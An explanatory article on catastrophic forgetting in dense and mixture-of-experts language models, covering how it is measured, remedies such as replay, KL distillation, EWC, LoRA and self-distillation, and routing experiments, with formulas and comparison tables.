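# Catastrophic forgetting in modular and dense language models

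## What forgetting is, and what makes a language model modular

Catastrophic forgetting is a neural network's loss of existing abilities when it is trained further on new data. Large language models are prone to it. For example, further training on medical papers or Korean text can make a general model better at medicine or Korean but worse at arithmetic, general knowledge or following instructions.

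One proposed remedy is to change the model's architecture. In an ordinary, or dense, model, every weight helps process every piece of text. In a modular model, some of the weights sit in separate blocks, called experts or modules, and each piece of text uses only a few of these blocks. Many researchers expect modular models to forget less, since training on medical text could change the blocks that handle medicine without changing the others. Whether modular models do forget less depends on how they compute and how developers train them.

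### Inside a transformer

Almost all current language models are transformers. Text is split into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. An embedding table maps each token to a vector (a list of numbers), and the vectors pass through a stack of layers, each with two main parts. The first part, attention, lets the vector at one position take in information from earlier positions, so the vector for "it" can include information about the noun that "it" refers to. The second part, the feed-forward network, transforms each position's vector on its own. Small normalisation steps keep the numbers in a workable range. After the last layer, the model scores every token in the vocabulary by comparing the final vector with that token's output embedding, then turns the scores into probabilities for the next token.

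What the model has learned is stored in the weights of these parts. Training adjusts them to lower the loss, which for next-word prediction is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct token. One training step is

$$\theta_{i+1} = \theta_i - \eta \,\nabla L(\theta_i)$$

where $\theta$ stands for all the weights, $\eta$ is the learning rate (the step size), and $\nabla L$ is the gradient of the loss on the current batch of data, the direction in which the loss rises fastest.

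Pretraining repeats this step over an enormous general corpus. Continued pretraining repeats it on raw text from a new domain, meaning text or tasks of one kind, such as code, medicine or a new language. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) uses example prompts paired with the desired answers. Continued pretraining and SFT both start from the pretrained weights and change them.

### Why new data damages old abilities

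The gradient $g$ in that formula comes from the new data alone. Let $g_{old}$ be the gradient of the loss on some earlier task. For a small step, the old loss changes by about $-\eta \langle g, g_{old} \rangle$, where the angle brackets denote the inner product, so the old loss falls if the inner product is positive and rises if it is negative. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato (2017), in *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning*, use this test during training. Their method stores some examples from each old task, recomputes their gradients at every step, and corrects the new gradient if its inner product with any of them is negative.

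Ordinary fine-tuning has no such check. During pretraining, general text keeps recurring and repairs the damage, but a fine-tuning run on contracts may contain only contracts. Replay restores some of the repair by mixing old or general data into the new training data. This requires suitable data, and the developers of most modern models keep some or all of their pretraining data private.

Unfamiliar text also leaves room for more damage per step. Prashant, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates*, proved that under standard boundedness assumptions the rise in old-task loss from one step is at most

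$$C_1\,\eta\sqrt{L} + C_2\,\eta^2 L$$

with $L$ the loss on the current batch and $C_1$, $C_2$ constants. This is a ceiling, so a high loss does not guarantee forgetting. But text from a new domain is just the sort of text that a model predicts badly at first.

*Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999) recounts a 1989 experiment by Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen that showed how severe forgetting can be. A small network learned the 17 sums that involve adding one, and then began on the sums that involve adding two. Within five trials on the new sums, its accuracy on the old ones dropped from 100% to 20%. It was 1% after ten trials and zero by the fifteenth. People who learn one list of word pairs and then a conflicting one also forget the first list, but gradually.

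French attributes catastrophic forgetting to the single set of shared weights that also lets a network generalise from one example to similar ones. Because the weights are shared, a change made for one pattern affects all the others. French also reports that when a domain has a lot of internal structure, and the network has first trained on random samples of it, later learning in that domain stops causing catastrophic interference. A pretrained language model is in roughly that position, provided that the new data resemble the old.

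### Experts and routers

A mixture-of-experts (MoE) layer replaces the single feed-forward network with several parallel ones, the experts, and adds a router, a small learned function that scores them for each token. Shazeer, Mirhoseini and colleagues (2017), in *Outrageously Large Neural Networks*, introduced the sparse version, in which only the few best-scoring experts do any work. Leaving out the random noise that they added to the scores during training, the layer computes

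$$r = W_r x, \qquad y = \sum_{i \in S} \frac{e^{r_i}}{\sum_{j \in S} e^{r_j}}\, E_i(x)$$

Here $x$ is the token's vector, $W_r$ is the router's weight matrix, $r_i$ is the score of expert $i$, $S$ is the set of the $k$ highest-scoring experts, and $E_i(x)$ is the output of expert $i$.

Suppose a layer has four experts, $k$ is 2, and a token gets the scores 2.0, 1.0, 0.1 and −1.0. The layer keeps experts 1 and 2. Since $e^2$ is about 7.39 and $e^1$ about 2.72, their weights are about 0.73 and 0.27, and the layer's output is 0.73 times expert 1's output plus 0.27 times expert 2's. Experts 3 and 4 don't run for this token, so they receive no gradient from it, which is the basis of the case for modularity.

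An MoE model therefore has two sizes. Total parameters are all the weights it stores, and active parameters are the ones it uses for one token. *FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) introduces a family of models built from separately trained experts. The largest have 37 billion total parameters and 20 billion active ones.

Much of an MoE model is not modular. Every input passes through the shared layers (attention, embeddings, normalisation and the output layer), whichever experts the router picks. The router also handles every token.

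### Three designs called modular

The word "modular" covers designs that differ in what the new training is allowed to change.

The simplest modular language model is a sparse one whose experts, router and other parts are all trained together. Shazeer and colleagues trained such a model to gain capacity with little computation. Fine-tuning it in the usual way can change every weight, so any protection against forgetting has to come from the routing.

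Another design extends an existing model by freezing the old experts, adding a new one to each layer, and training the additions on the new domain. Most of the protection against forgetting comes from the freezing. Two well-known examples are DEMix (Gururangan, Lewis and colleagues, 2021, *DEMIX Layers*) and the extension procedure in *ModuleFormer* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2023).

Researchers can also assemble a model from experts trained separately. *Branch-Train-MiX* (2024) starts with one pretrained model, trains several copies independently on different datasets, and merges them into a single MoE for further fine-tuning. Shi and colleagues wanted to avoid that joint fine-tuning because their intended users are organisations that cannot pool their data. They found that experts trained in full isolation drift too far apart to merge well, so they trained each new expert alongside an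 anchor expert, a frozen copy of the original model's feed-forward weights. Because every contributor uses the same anchor, the separately trained experts can still work in one model. In *Train Separately, Merge Together*, Morrison, Adhikesaven and colleagues (2026) applied the idea to the later stages of training, with separate experts for mathematics, code, tool use and safety.

### Measuring what a model has lost

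The simplest measure is the change in a test score. Run a benchmark of general knowledge before and after fine-tuning and subtract.

A more sensitive measure is the change in loss on held-out text from the old domains. Papers often convert the loss to perplexity, which is $e$ raised to the average loss per token; lower is better. In *A Deafening Silence*, Han, Song and Park (2026) trained the 410-million-parameter Pythia model further on different domains and recorded how much its loss rose on the others. Training on mathematics raised the loss by 0.043, which multiplies perplexity by about 1.04. Training on Korean raised it by 0.657, which nearly doubles perplexity. This fits French's observation about structured domains, since the model was originally trained mostly on English, with much mathematical text and very little Korean.

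For a model that learns several tasks in a row, the usual summary is backward transfer (BWT), which Lopez-Paz and Ranzato defined. Write $R_{i,j}$ for the score on task $j$ just after the model has finished training on task $i$. With $T$ tasks,

$$\mathrm{BWT} = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{i=1}^{T-1}\left(R_{T,i} - R_{i,i}\right)$$

For each task except the last, this takes the score at the very end minus the score when the task was fresh, and averages the differences. Here is an invented model that learns law, then medicine, then code:

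| After training on | Law | Medicine | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 80 | 42 | 20 |
| Medicine | 70 | 75 | 25 |
| Code | 60 | 71 | 85 |

The law score fell from 80 to 60, a change of −20, and the medicine score fell from 75 to 71, a change of −4. BWT is the average of these two changes, −12. Code is excluded because it was the last domain trained.

BWT is a single number, so it leaves out differences between tasks, such as the loss on law being five times the loss on medicine. More seriously for language models, it covers only the tasks in the sequence, so a model could lose much of its general knowledge from pretraining while its BWT stayed near zero. A low test score can also overstate the loss. French describes experiments in which networks that seemed to have forgotten everything relearned the old material very quickly, though later work found that not all forgetting is so easily reversed.

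### Stability and plasticity

Suppose a model with frozen weights goes through the same three courses, starting at 45 in law, 40 in medicine and 20 in code. Its scores never change, so every row of its table is 45, 40, 20. Its BWT is 0, which means it forgot nothing, but its average final score is 35, compared with 72 for the model that forgot.

A forgetting score is nearly meaningless on its own, because a model that learns nothing also forgets nothing. A learner has to be stable enough to keep what it has learned and plastic enough to learn something new, a tension that has long been called the stability–plasticity problem.

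Some fine-tuning methods teach a model new facts but damage its existing knowledge, while others preserve that knowledge but teach it little. Prashant and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, a four-billion-parameter model, on facts about 200 invented authors. Before training, it scored 53.5% on multiple-choice questions about them. Standard fine-tuning raised that score to 83.5% but lowered the model's score on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, by 19.6 points. Another method, which leaves out of training the tokens that are hardest for the model to predict, caused no average loss across four general benchmarks. However, the model then scored only 53.8% on the new facts, so it had learned almost nothing. The learning-rate schedule that Prashant and colleagues proposed came close to both teaching the new facts and preserving existing knowledge on this task, so the trade-off is not inevitable.

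Giving each task its own parameters prevents forgetting but can keep tasks from benefiting from one another. In one of Lopez-Paz and Ranzato's experiments, networks learned 20 tasks of recognising handwritten digits, with the digits rotated to a different angle in each task. Using a small separate network for each task necessarily gave a BWT of zero, and average accuracy was 67% after five passes through the data. One larger shared network, trained with their method and a small store of old examples, reached 89% with a BWT of −2 points. The separate networks could not share what they learned about digits. Liu and Nguyen (2026) describe the same dilemma in *CP-MoE* for MoE models that learn tasks one after another, where strictly isolating experts blocks useful transfer between tasks but unrestricted updates overwrite important knowledge.

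### The argument in four premises

The idea that experts reduce interference is older than the transformer. In *Evaluation of Adaptive Mixtures of Competing Experts*, Nowlan and Hinton (1991) argued that one network trained on different subtasks at different times has strong interference, and that several experts with a gating network (an early router) can reduce it. Their mixtures recognised vowels better than single networks did, but the researchers trained on all the vowels together, so the experiment did not test forgetting.

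Applied to language models, the argument needs four premises:

1. Forgetting comes from overwriting weights that old and new inputs share.
2. Experts confine the overwriting, because new data change only the experts they use.
3. Old inputs keep reaching the old experts.
4. The layers that stay shared need not change for the model to learn the new domain.

If premises 2 to 4 held exactly and the old experts were left untouched, the model's behaviour on old inputs would not change at all, which is a stronger conclusion than "modular models forget less". An old input would pass through the same embeddings, attention and experts in the first layer, so the output of that layer would be exactly the same, and so would the output of every later layer. Any forgetting in a modular model must therefore come from a place where one of these premises fails.

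Premise 1 is nearly true by definition, since a model's output depends only on its input and its weights. Han and colleagues tested which weights matter by freezing one group at a time during training and measuring how much forgetting disappeared. When they taught models Korean, freezing the output-embedding entries with the smallest gradients removed 31% to 51% of the forgetting in five of their six settings. Those entries belong mostly to tokens that rarely occur in Korean text. Each training step slightly lowers the scores of absent tokens, and the optimiser (the rule that sets the size of each weight's update) magnifies these tiny changes. The model gradually loses old vocabulary without new knowledge replacing it, and this happens in a shared layer that experts do not protect. With English instruction data, freezing the feed-forward networks removed 28% to 45% of the forgetting, while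 freezing the output embeddings removed at most 12%. Experts are in the feed-forward networks, so their location suits some kinds of new data but not others.

Premise 2 follows from the formula for a single token, but a fine-tuning run contains millions of tokens. If those tokens together use every expert, every expert changes. Shazeer and colleagues saw experts specialise by syntax and meaning, which don't necessarily match domains like law or code. They also added a penalty for uneven use of the experts within a batch, to stop the router from favouring a few. If a penalty like that were kept on during fine-tuning, it would spread a batch of purely medical text across all the experts. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Head Attention as a Source of Catastrophic Forgetting in MoE Transformers*, measured a BWT of −11.2 points in a small MoE model whose expert use was sparse and well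 balanced.

Premise 3 can fail even when every old weight is frozen. In the earlier example, a token had scores of 2.0, 1.0, 0.1 and −1.0. If a fifth expert, added for a new domain, scores 1.5 on that token, expert 2 drops out of the top two, expert 1's share of the output falls from 0.73 to 0.62, and the new expert supplies the remaining 0.38. This is routing drift, in which old inputs go to different experts after the model is extended or trained further. The risk is greater if the router keeps learning. *MoB* (2025) calls the learned router a critical flaw in the approach, because it is itself a network that forgets.

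Premise 4 again involves a trade-off between stability and plasticity. LoRA, a common way to fine-tune dense models, also freezes the original weights and trains only small low-rank matrices added to them. Those matrices act on every input, including old ones, so freezing alone does not prevent forgetting. A modular model with frozen shared layers avoids that problem, but only the new experts can learn. In Han and colleagues' Korean experiments, freezing the drifting output embeddings did not reduce learning. Morrison and colleagues found that freezing all the shared layers worked for continued pretraining on a new domain, but it made their experts markedly worse during instruction tuning and reinforcement learning, so they had to let the shared layers change.

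## How much dense models forget, and what ordinary remedies do

Modular designs are worth their extra complexity only if they forget less than a dense model trained with reasonable care. For the FlexOlmo study, Shi and colleagues trained dense models to compare with their merged one. They trained a 7-billion-weight model on a trillion tokens of public web text, then continued training seven copies for 50 billion tokens each, every copy on a single domain with no general text mixed in.

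| Continued on | MMLU | BBH | Average of all tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (the public model) | 55.9 | 35.7 | 42.4 |
| Educational text | 56.5 | 40.3 | 41.6 |
| Reddit | 56.1 | 19.7 | 30.7 |
| Mathematics | 50.6 | 45.6 | 41.8 |
| News | 36.4 | 30.9 | 32.5 |
| Academic papers | 33.8 | 32.4 | 29.5 |
| Creative writing | 31.5 | 27.6 | 31.7 |
| Code | 29.5 | 38.1 | 30.7 |

BBH is a set of 23 difficult reasoning tasks. The last column also covers tests of mathematics, coding, news writing and poetry, among others.

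The code model's MMLU score is worse than it looks, because the questions have four options and guessing earns about 25%. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, give a correction. If a model either knows an answer or picks at random among $k$ options, and its accuracy is $a$, the share of answers it really knows is

$$\frac{k\,a - 1}{k - 1}$$

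By this formula the public model knew about 41% of the MMLU answers, the news model 15% and the code model 6%.

Similarity of subject doesn't explain the differences. Academic papers are closer to the content of MMLU than Reddit posts are, but the model trained further on papers lost 22 points and the one trained further on Reddit lost none. The form of the text may matter more. Textbooks, maths problem sets and Reddit threads are full of questions followed by answers, while news stories, fiction, papers and source code mostly aren't. This guess fits the table, but Shi and colleagues did not test it.

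Much of the forgetting also doesn't show up in MMLU scores. The Reddit model kept its MMLU score but lost almost half its BBH score, and its poetry score fell from 47.8 to 8.6. The educational model looks unharmed on MMLU, but its news writing score fell from 76.0 to 57.6. All seven models ended with a lower average than the public model. Some improved a lot in their own domain, such as the maths model, which rose from 8.2 to 53.1 on mathematics. The news model gained only 1.7 points on news writing and lost nearly 20 on MMLU.

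### When forgetting is severe

Bethune, Grangier and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection*, made 1,500 fine-tuning runs to find out what forgetting depends on. They used dense models of 41 million to 1.27 billion weights, 12 domains, and between 300,000 and 30 million tokens of new text. Their measure of forgetting was the rise in loss on general pretraining text, and this formula predicted the resulting loss to within about 1%:

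$$L_{after} = L_{before} + \frac{A\,D^{\beta}}{\left((1 + Bp)\,N\right)^{\alpha}} + E$$

$D$ is the number of new tokens, $N$ the number of weights, and $p$ the fraction of general text in the training mix. The other letters are constants that differ by domain. For scientific papers, $\beta$ is 0.30 and $\alpha$ is 0.74, so training on ten times as much new text doubles the main term, while using a model ten times larger divides it by about 5.5. Text unlike the pretraining data caused more forgetting. Ten times as much new text multiplies the main term by about 2.8 for a set of mathematics exercises, but only by 1.3 for Wikipedia.

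Shi and colleagues used more than a thousand times as much new text as the largest of these runs. The trend would suggest large losses, although the formula is not reliable that far outside its range.

Size helps partly because larger models have more spare capacity. Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, fine-tuned two six-million-weight models on Spanish, with a penalty for changing their old behaviour. One was pretrained on 20 tokens per weight, and it got better at Spanish without getting worse at English. The other was pretrained on 17,000 tokens per weight and had little spare capacity left, so it got worse at English whenever it got better at Spanish.

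The public model in the FlexOlmo study was trained on only about 143 tokens per weight. It probably had room for the new domains, and its copies forgot because nothing in their training protected the old abilities. Some developers, however, train small models on up to 60,000 tokens per weight because small models cost less to run. Adding new weights, as some modular designs do, gives such a model more room, which a better training recipe can't do.

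### Fine-tuning does not always hurt

Companies that release specialised models seem to avoid losses like those in the table. Harmon and colleagues compared almost 30 models with their starting versions on 12 benchmarks. They counted individual questions that went from right to wrong, so gains on some questions could not hide losses on others. Qwen2.5 models whose developers had continued their pretraining on code or mathematics showed low to moderate forgetting, and the larger ones forgot less. Among models fine-tuned on large sets of reasoning examples, those trained on a broad mix of subjects forgot moderately at most, while some trained only on code forgot a lot. The models differ in many ways, and Harmon and colleagues found no single factor that accounted for the results.

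Other recent experiments found much greater losses. *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that SFT lowered general-capability scores by 33.2 points on average. Such losses can also spoil the new skill. In one of the paper's tests, the model must solve a maths problem and answer only in lowercase letters, so a model that has become good at maths but bad at following instructions fails.

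Forgetting can also be very uneven across subjects. *SAE as a Crystal Ball* (2026) tested Llama-3-8B-Instruct after SFT on LIMO, a small collection of worked reasoning problems. Performance on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, fell in all 14 subject groups, by 12.0% in engineering, 5.7% in physics, 0.9% in mathematics and 0.1% in business.

The learning rate explains a good part of the disagreement. In *SFT Doesn't Always Hurt General Capabilities*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned three models of 3 to 4 billion weights on medical calculations from patient notes and tracked their average score on instruction following, arithmetic and coding. At a learning rate of $5 \times 10^{-6}$, the models scored 55.8% on the medical task and 38.1% on the general tests. At $10^{-6}$, they scored 53.4% and 69.2%. The lower rate therefore reduced the medical score by 2.4 points but left the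 general score 31 points higher. Many of the papers that reported severe forgetting had used the higher rate or four times that rate.

Lower learning rates require more training steps, and Marek and colleagues found that below a certain rate the extra steps gave no further protection against forgetting. Lin and colleagues still saw some loss of general ability at the low rate, and they did not test mixture-of-experts models. Still, outperforming a dense model trained at a poorly chosen learning rate is only weak evidence in favor of a modular model.

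### Erased, or no longer triggered?

A lower score can mean that the model has lost the knowledge, or that it no longer uses it when asked in the usual way. Harmon and colleagues read wrong answers and found many of the second kind. A model specialised in code, when asked who was president of the United States, might answer and then continue into code, so the scoring program could not extract the answer. Other models answered multiple-choice questions with a number instead of the option's letter. Putting a few worked examples in the prompt reduced the problem, so in those cases the knowledge had survived.

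Fine-tuning can also suppress a model's habits. In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Olmo-3-7B-Think, which reasons at length before it answers, on medical answers that contained no reasoning. Its average response shrank from 4,612 tokens to 3,273, and its accuracy on the medical task itself fell from 31.2% to 23.5%.

Not all of the lost abilities are merely dormant. Shenfeld and colleagues also tried to repair the model after SFT by training it to match the original model's outputs on general prompts. This restored only some of the lost abilities, which is odd if they were all dormant, though a longer repair might have restored more. The nearly full models that Marek and colleagues trained are stronger evidence, because they lost English even under a penalty designed to protect it.

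The dense code model in the FlexOlmo study scored close to chance on MMLU, but its BBH score rose from 35.7 to 38.1, which would be unlikely if its general abilities were ruined. Some of the MMLU loss may therefore be a failure to answer in the expected form rather than forgetting. Nobody has reported how quickly the model relearns, which would help distinguish the two.

Routing drift can also leave old knowledge stored but unused in a modular model. Tests of factual recall may miss the loss of behaviors such as following instructions, and according to *CapTrack* (2026), most research on forgetting has focused on factual knowledge.

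### Replay

When a fraction $p$ of the training mix is replayed text, the loss becomes

$$L = (1 - p)\,L_{new} + p\,L_{old}$$

Bethune and colleagues found that mixing 1% general text into the training data prevented most forgetting, with almost no effect on learning. In their formula for scientific papers, $B$ is 544, so adding this 1% ($p = 0.01$) has the same effect as making the model 6.4 times larger, and it cuts the main forgetting term to about a quarter. When new text was scarce, a little general text also improved performance on the new domain by reducing overfitting.

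Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *MoE-CT*, taught Qwen models ten additional languages with 20 billion tokens of new text. Forgetting of Chinese and English almost disappeared only when the training data had about five times as much Chinese and English text as new text. At that ratio, the models learned the new languages less well, and training used about 120 billion tokens instead of 20 billion.

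Bethune and colleagues recommend 1% old text, while Li and colleagues needed over 80%. The amount of new text probably explains some of the gap, since Li and colleagues used more than 600 times as much as Bethune and colleagues did in their largest runs. Bethune and colleagues also stopped each run when its loss on held-out new text was lowest, and they measured forgetting by average loss on web text rather than by benchmarks.

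The kind of old text may also matter. Li and colleagues took theirs from public collections because Qwen's pretraining data are not public. Marek and colleagues replayed another model's pretraining data while fine-tuning Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on Verilog, a language for describing computer hardware, and forgetting was worse than with no replay. A likely reason is that the substitute text was itself a new domain for the model to learn.

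When earlier training data is missing, a language model can generate a substitute. Marek and colleagues prompted Llama with only the token that marks the start of a text, and it produced documents like those in its pretraining data, including a clinical trial abstract, a text about Cinderella and Python code. In a smaller experiment, they trained a model with two million weights on addition, then reversing digits, sorting digits and modular addition. Before each new task, they froze a copy of the model and sampled examples of the earlier tasks from it. The model lost its earlier skills under ordinary training but kept them all when it also trained on these samples.

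### Distillation from the old model

Replay can also use the old model's predictions in place of the replayed words. Distillation means training one model (the student) to match another (the teacher). Here the teacher is a frozen copy of the model before fine-tuning, and the training loss becomes

$$L = L_{new} + \lambda \sum_{y} p_{old}(y)\,\log\frac{p_{old}(y)}{p_{new}(y)}$$

The sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, here averaged over the tokens of the replayed text. It is zero when the old and new models' probabilities match for every possible next token $y$. If the old model gave "Paris" a probability of 0.9 and all other tokens combined 0.1, and the new one gives 0.6 and 0.4, the divergence is about 0.23. Training then pushes the new model back towards the old probabilities, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly.

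In the Verilog experiment, the KL penalty almost eliminated forgetting, whether it used text the model had written itself or another model's data. Another model's data works because the penalty only discourages the model from changing its predictions on that text and does not teach it the text. Marek and colleagues also fine-tuned a 205-million-weight model on mathematics, and the model again forgot least with the KL penalty and only slightly more with ordinary replay.

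The penalty requires a moderate amount of extra storage and computation. The old model must be kept and run on every replay batch, and most of these experiments used one replay batch for each batch of new data, which at least doubles the computation per step. The penalty can protect only abilities that the replayed text uses, so an ability that seldom appears in the model's own samples may still fade.

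### Penalties on changing important weights

Elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which James Kirkpatrick and colleagues introduced in 2017, protects the weights directly and needs no old text during the new training. It adds a penalty for moving each weight away from its old value $\theta^*_i$:

$$L(\theta) = L_{new}(\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2} \sum_i F_i\,(\theta_i - \theta^*_i)^2$$

$F_i$ is the Fisher information of weight $i$. Averaging the squared gradient of the old model's log-probability with respect to that weight, over old data, gives an estimate of it. A large value means small changes to the weight alter the model's predictions a lot. With $\lambda = 1$, moving a weight by 0.1 adds a penalty of 0.02 if its $F_i$ is 4, and 0.00005 if its $F_i$ is 0.01. Training on the new task can therefore freely change the weights that the old tasks barely depend on.

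The penalty approximates the KL divergence for small changes to the weights. It ignores interactions between weights, so two changes that are harmless separately can do damage together. It also requires storing the old value and $F_i$ for every weight, which adds 14 billion numbers for a 7-billion-weight model.

Lin and colleagues tested a simpler relative of elastic weight consolidation (EWC) that treats all weights as equally important. At the higher learning rate, it raised the general score only from 38.1% to 39.5%. Estimating each weight's importance, as EWC does, might help more, but lowering the learning rate raised the score by 31 points and required no extra storage.

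### LoRA

LoRA replaces a frozen weight matrix $W$ with $W + BA$, where $B$ and $A$ are small trainable matrices. If $W$ is 4,096 × 4,096 and the inner dimension of $BA$ is 16, LoRA trains about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million, which saves a great deal of memory. Removing $BA$ restores the old model exactly, but it also removes the new skill.

LoRA is known for learning less and forgetting less than ordinary training, and some experiments support this. Li and colleagues continued training Qwen-7B on their multilingual data both ways. Ordinary training lowered MMLU from 42.7 to 39.2 and raised XCOPA, a multilingual reasoning test, from 61.6 to 69.8. LoRA left MMLU slightly higher, at 43.3, but raised XCOPA only to 62.3.

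In other experiments, LoRA learned less than ordinary fine-tuning and forgot more. This happened in the 205-million-weight experiment by Marek and colleagues, and Lin and colleagues had a similar result with Qwen3-4B. There, ordinary fine-tuning at the low learning rate scored 54.8% on the medical task and 78.4% on the general tests, while LoRA's best scores at either rate were 23.7% and 76.4%. A comparison in which LoRA is the only dense method is therefore weak evidence of what dense models can do.

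### Training on the model's own answers

SFT trains a model to imitate text from another source, and much of the harm may come from parts of that text that teach it nothing. *Learning What to Imitate* (2026) examines "confident conflicts", where the model is sure of one next token but the training text has another. When the 1.7-billion-weight Qwen3 model trained on solutions from a larger Qwen3 model, many of these conflicts were over spaces, line breaks, formatting symbols and digits. Training on its own solutions mostly avoided them. The model trained this way scored 63.3 on MMLU and 41.7 on instruction following, compared with 61.0 and 38.8 for the version that imitated the larger model, but it did slightly worse on a test of common sense.

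Reinforcement learning (RL) also trains on the model's own answers, by rewarding the correct ones. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, compared it with SFT on a 3-billion-weight Qwen model, for mathematics, science questions and tool use. They trained dozens of models with different settings and compared the best trade-offs each method could reach between learning the new skill and keeping old ones. As the new skill improved, scores on unrelated benchmarks hardly moved with RL but fell with SFT, most sharply in mathematics.

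The best predictor of forgetting was how far the model's answers on the new task had moved from the original model's, measured by KL divergence. It explained 71% of the variation among the language models. A small image experiment helps explain why. A network had to say whether a handwritten digit was even or odd, and any even digit counted as a correct label for an image of an even digit. SFT with arbitrary correct labels caused more forgetting than RL, which let the network keep whichever correct answers it already favoured. But SFT with the correct labels nearest to the network's existing answers caused even less forgetting than RL. Forgetting therefore depends on which correct answers the network is trained on, and RL is one way to choose them well.

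Harmon and colleagues, by contrast, saw similar forgetting from RL and SFT in released models. Those models were not matched for data or for skill on the new task, so the controlled comparison is better evidence about the methods. RL also needs a way to score answers automatically, which is often missing for subjects such as law or history.

Self-distillation fine-tuning, the method that Shenfeld and colleagues proposed in 2026, needs only example answers. It runs in three steps:

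1. The model sees a question together with an expert's answer, and in this condition it acts as the teacher.
2. The same model, without the expert's answer, writes its own response.
3. Training moves the probabilities of the model without the answer towards the teacher's, token by token, along that response.

On a tool-use task, a 7-billion-weight Qwen model solved 42% of problems alone and 100% with the expert's answer in view. The model with the answer in view acts as the teacher in self-distillation, and its outputs were closer to the original model's than those of an SFT model were (a KL divergence of 0.68 against 1.26). Across three skills, self-distillation was the only method tested that taught the new task without a significant loss elsewhere, although some loss remained. It took about 2.5 times the computation of SFT and four times as long. It also depends on the model's ability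 to learn from an example in the prompt. On science questions it beat SFT by seven points with 14 billion weights and by four with 7 billion, but did worse with 3 billion.

Later work has tried to extend the approach to smaller models. *Continually Post-training Small Models via Synthetic Self-distillation* (2026) reports near-zero forgetting across 14 benchmarks after medical training, averaged over three starting models. All of these results are for fine-tuning on questions and answers, which differs from continuing to train a model on 50 billion tokens of raw code. The methods tested for that are replay and the KL penalty, and the best results for both come from models with fewer than 1.3 billion weights.

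## Whether sparse routing protects a model that is fine-tuned as a whole

Dense models forget least when fine-tuning includes something that preserves their old abilities, such as replayed text or a KL penalty. A sparse model might get some of that protection without these measures, even when every weight can change, as long as the new text uses only some of its experts.

Sparse routing confines overwriting to some of the experts only if the router sends different domains to different experts and keeps doing so throughout the new training. OLMoE, an open MoE model, has 64 experts in each layer and sends each token to 8 of them. If its choices had nothing to do with the domain, a given expert would have a 7/8 chance of missing any one token and a less than two-in-a-million chance of missing 100 in a row. A training batch can hold millions of tokens, so every expert would change at every step.

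### ModuleFormer's routed layers

Shen and colleagues hoped that this kind of separation would emerge during pretraining on ordinary, unsorted text. Their architecture, ModuleFormer, routes attention as well as the feed-forward computation. Each layer of the model they used to test forgetting has 16 attention heads and 32 feed-forward experts, and routers pick four of each for every token. Most MoE models use the same attention layers for every token, so ModuleFormer shares much less of its network across tokens. The embeddings, output layer and routers are still shared.

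The heads also differ from ordinary ones in that each estimates how likely each earlier position is to match the current token and favors the most recent match. An older position gets weight only to the extent that no later one matched.

To stop the router from favouring a few experts, Shen and colleagues used a loss that rewards high mutual information between tokens and experts, meaning that the choice of expert should reveal as much as possible about the token. Leaving out constants, it is

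$$L_{MI} = -H(\bar p) + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{x} H(p_x)$$

Here $p_x$ is the router's set of probabilities over the experts for token $x$, and $\bar p$ is the average of those sets over the $n$ tokens in the batch. $H$ is the entropy, $-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$, which is zero when one expert has all the probability and largest when all experts have equal shares. The first term rewards even use of the experts across the batch, and the second rewards a sharp choice for each token. With four tokens and four experts, three extreme cases look like this:

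| Routing | $H(\bar p)$ | Average $H(p_x)$ | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every token spreads evenly over all four experts | 1.39 | 1.39 | 0 |
| Every token goes to expert 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Each token goes to a different expert | 1.39 | 0 | −1.39 |

The formula has no term for domains, so the loss is just as low if all four tokens in the last row come from the same medical paper.

Experts did specialize somewhat by domain, though. Shen and colleagues counted how often each expert ran on different parts of the Pile, the corpus they had used for pretraining. The model used similar experts for similar domains, and the differences between domains were larger than in a comparison model with a standard balancing penalty. They also fine-tuned a smaller version on Python with a loss that concentrates the work on few experts. About half of the modules then ran less than 0.3% as often as the busiest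 ones, and removing 40% to 50% of the weights did not hurt the model's coding. Training on Python can therefore leave a large part of the model untouched. But the researchers were trying to make a smaller Python model and tested it only on a coding benchmark, so we don't know from this experiment what happened to the model's other abilities.

### Learning a language with English in the mix

To test forgetting, Shen and colleagues continued pretraining two models for 6 billion tokens. Their modular model has 4 billion weights and uses 700 million per token. The dense model, GPT-Neo, has 2.7 billion weights and was pretrained on the same corpus. One run added German and another added Vietnamese, each mixed with English at four parts new language to one part English.

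The test was mLAMA, a benchmark of simple facts such as birthplaces and capital cities. For each fact, the model assigns a probability to one true sentence and two false ones, and it is correct if the true sentence gets the highest probability. Random guessing would be right about 33% of the time.

| | English, German run | German | English, Vietnamese run | Vietnamese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, before training | 78.6 | 64.5 | 78.6 | 58.9 |
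| Dense, all weights trained | 75.1 | 71.0 | 75.1 | 66.0 |
| Dense, LoRA | 75.8 | 66.3 | 75.3 | 60.4 |
| Modular, before training | 80.9 | 67.8 | 80.9 | 58.4 |
| Modular, all weights trained | 80.1 | 71.5 | 80.1 | 67.9 |
| Modular, new modules added | 79.5 | 69.9 | 79.5 | 64.5 |

When every weight could change, the dense model lost 3.5 points in English and the modular model lost 0.8. The modular model also gained more in Vietnamese (9.5 points against 7.1) but less in German (3.7 against 6.5). Adding new modules and freezing the old ones lowered its English score by 1.4 points, so in this experiment freezing protected English slightly less well than letting every weight in the modular model change.

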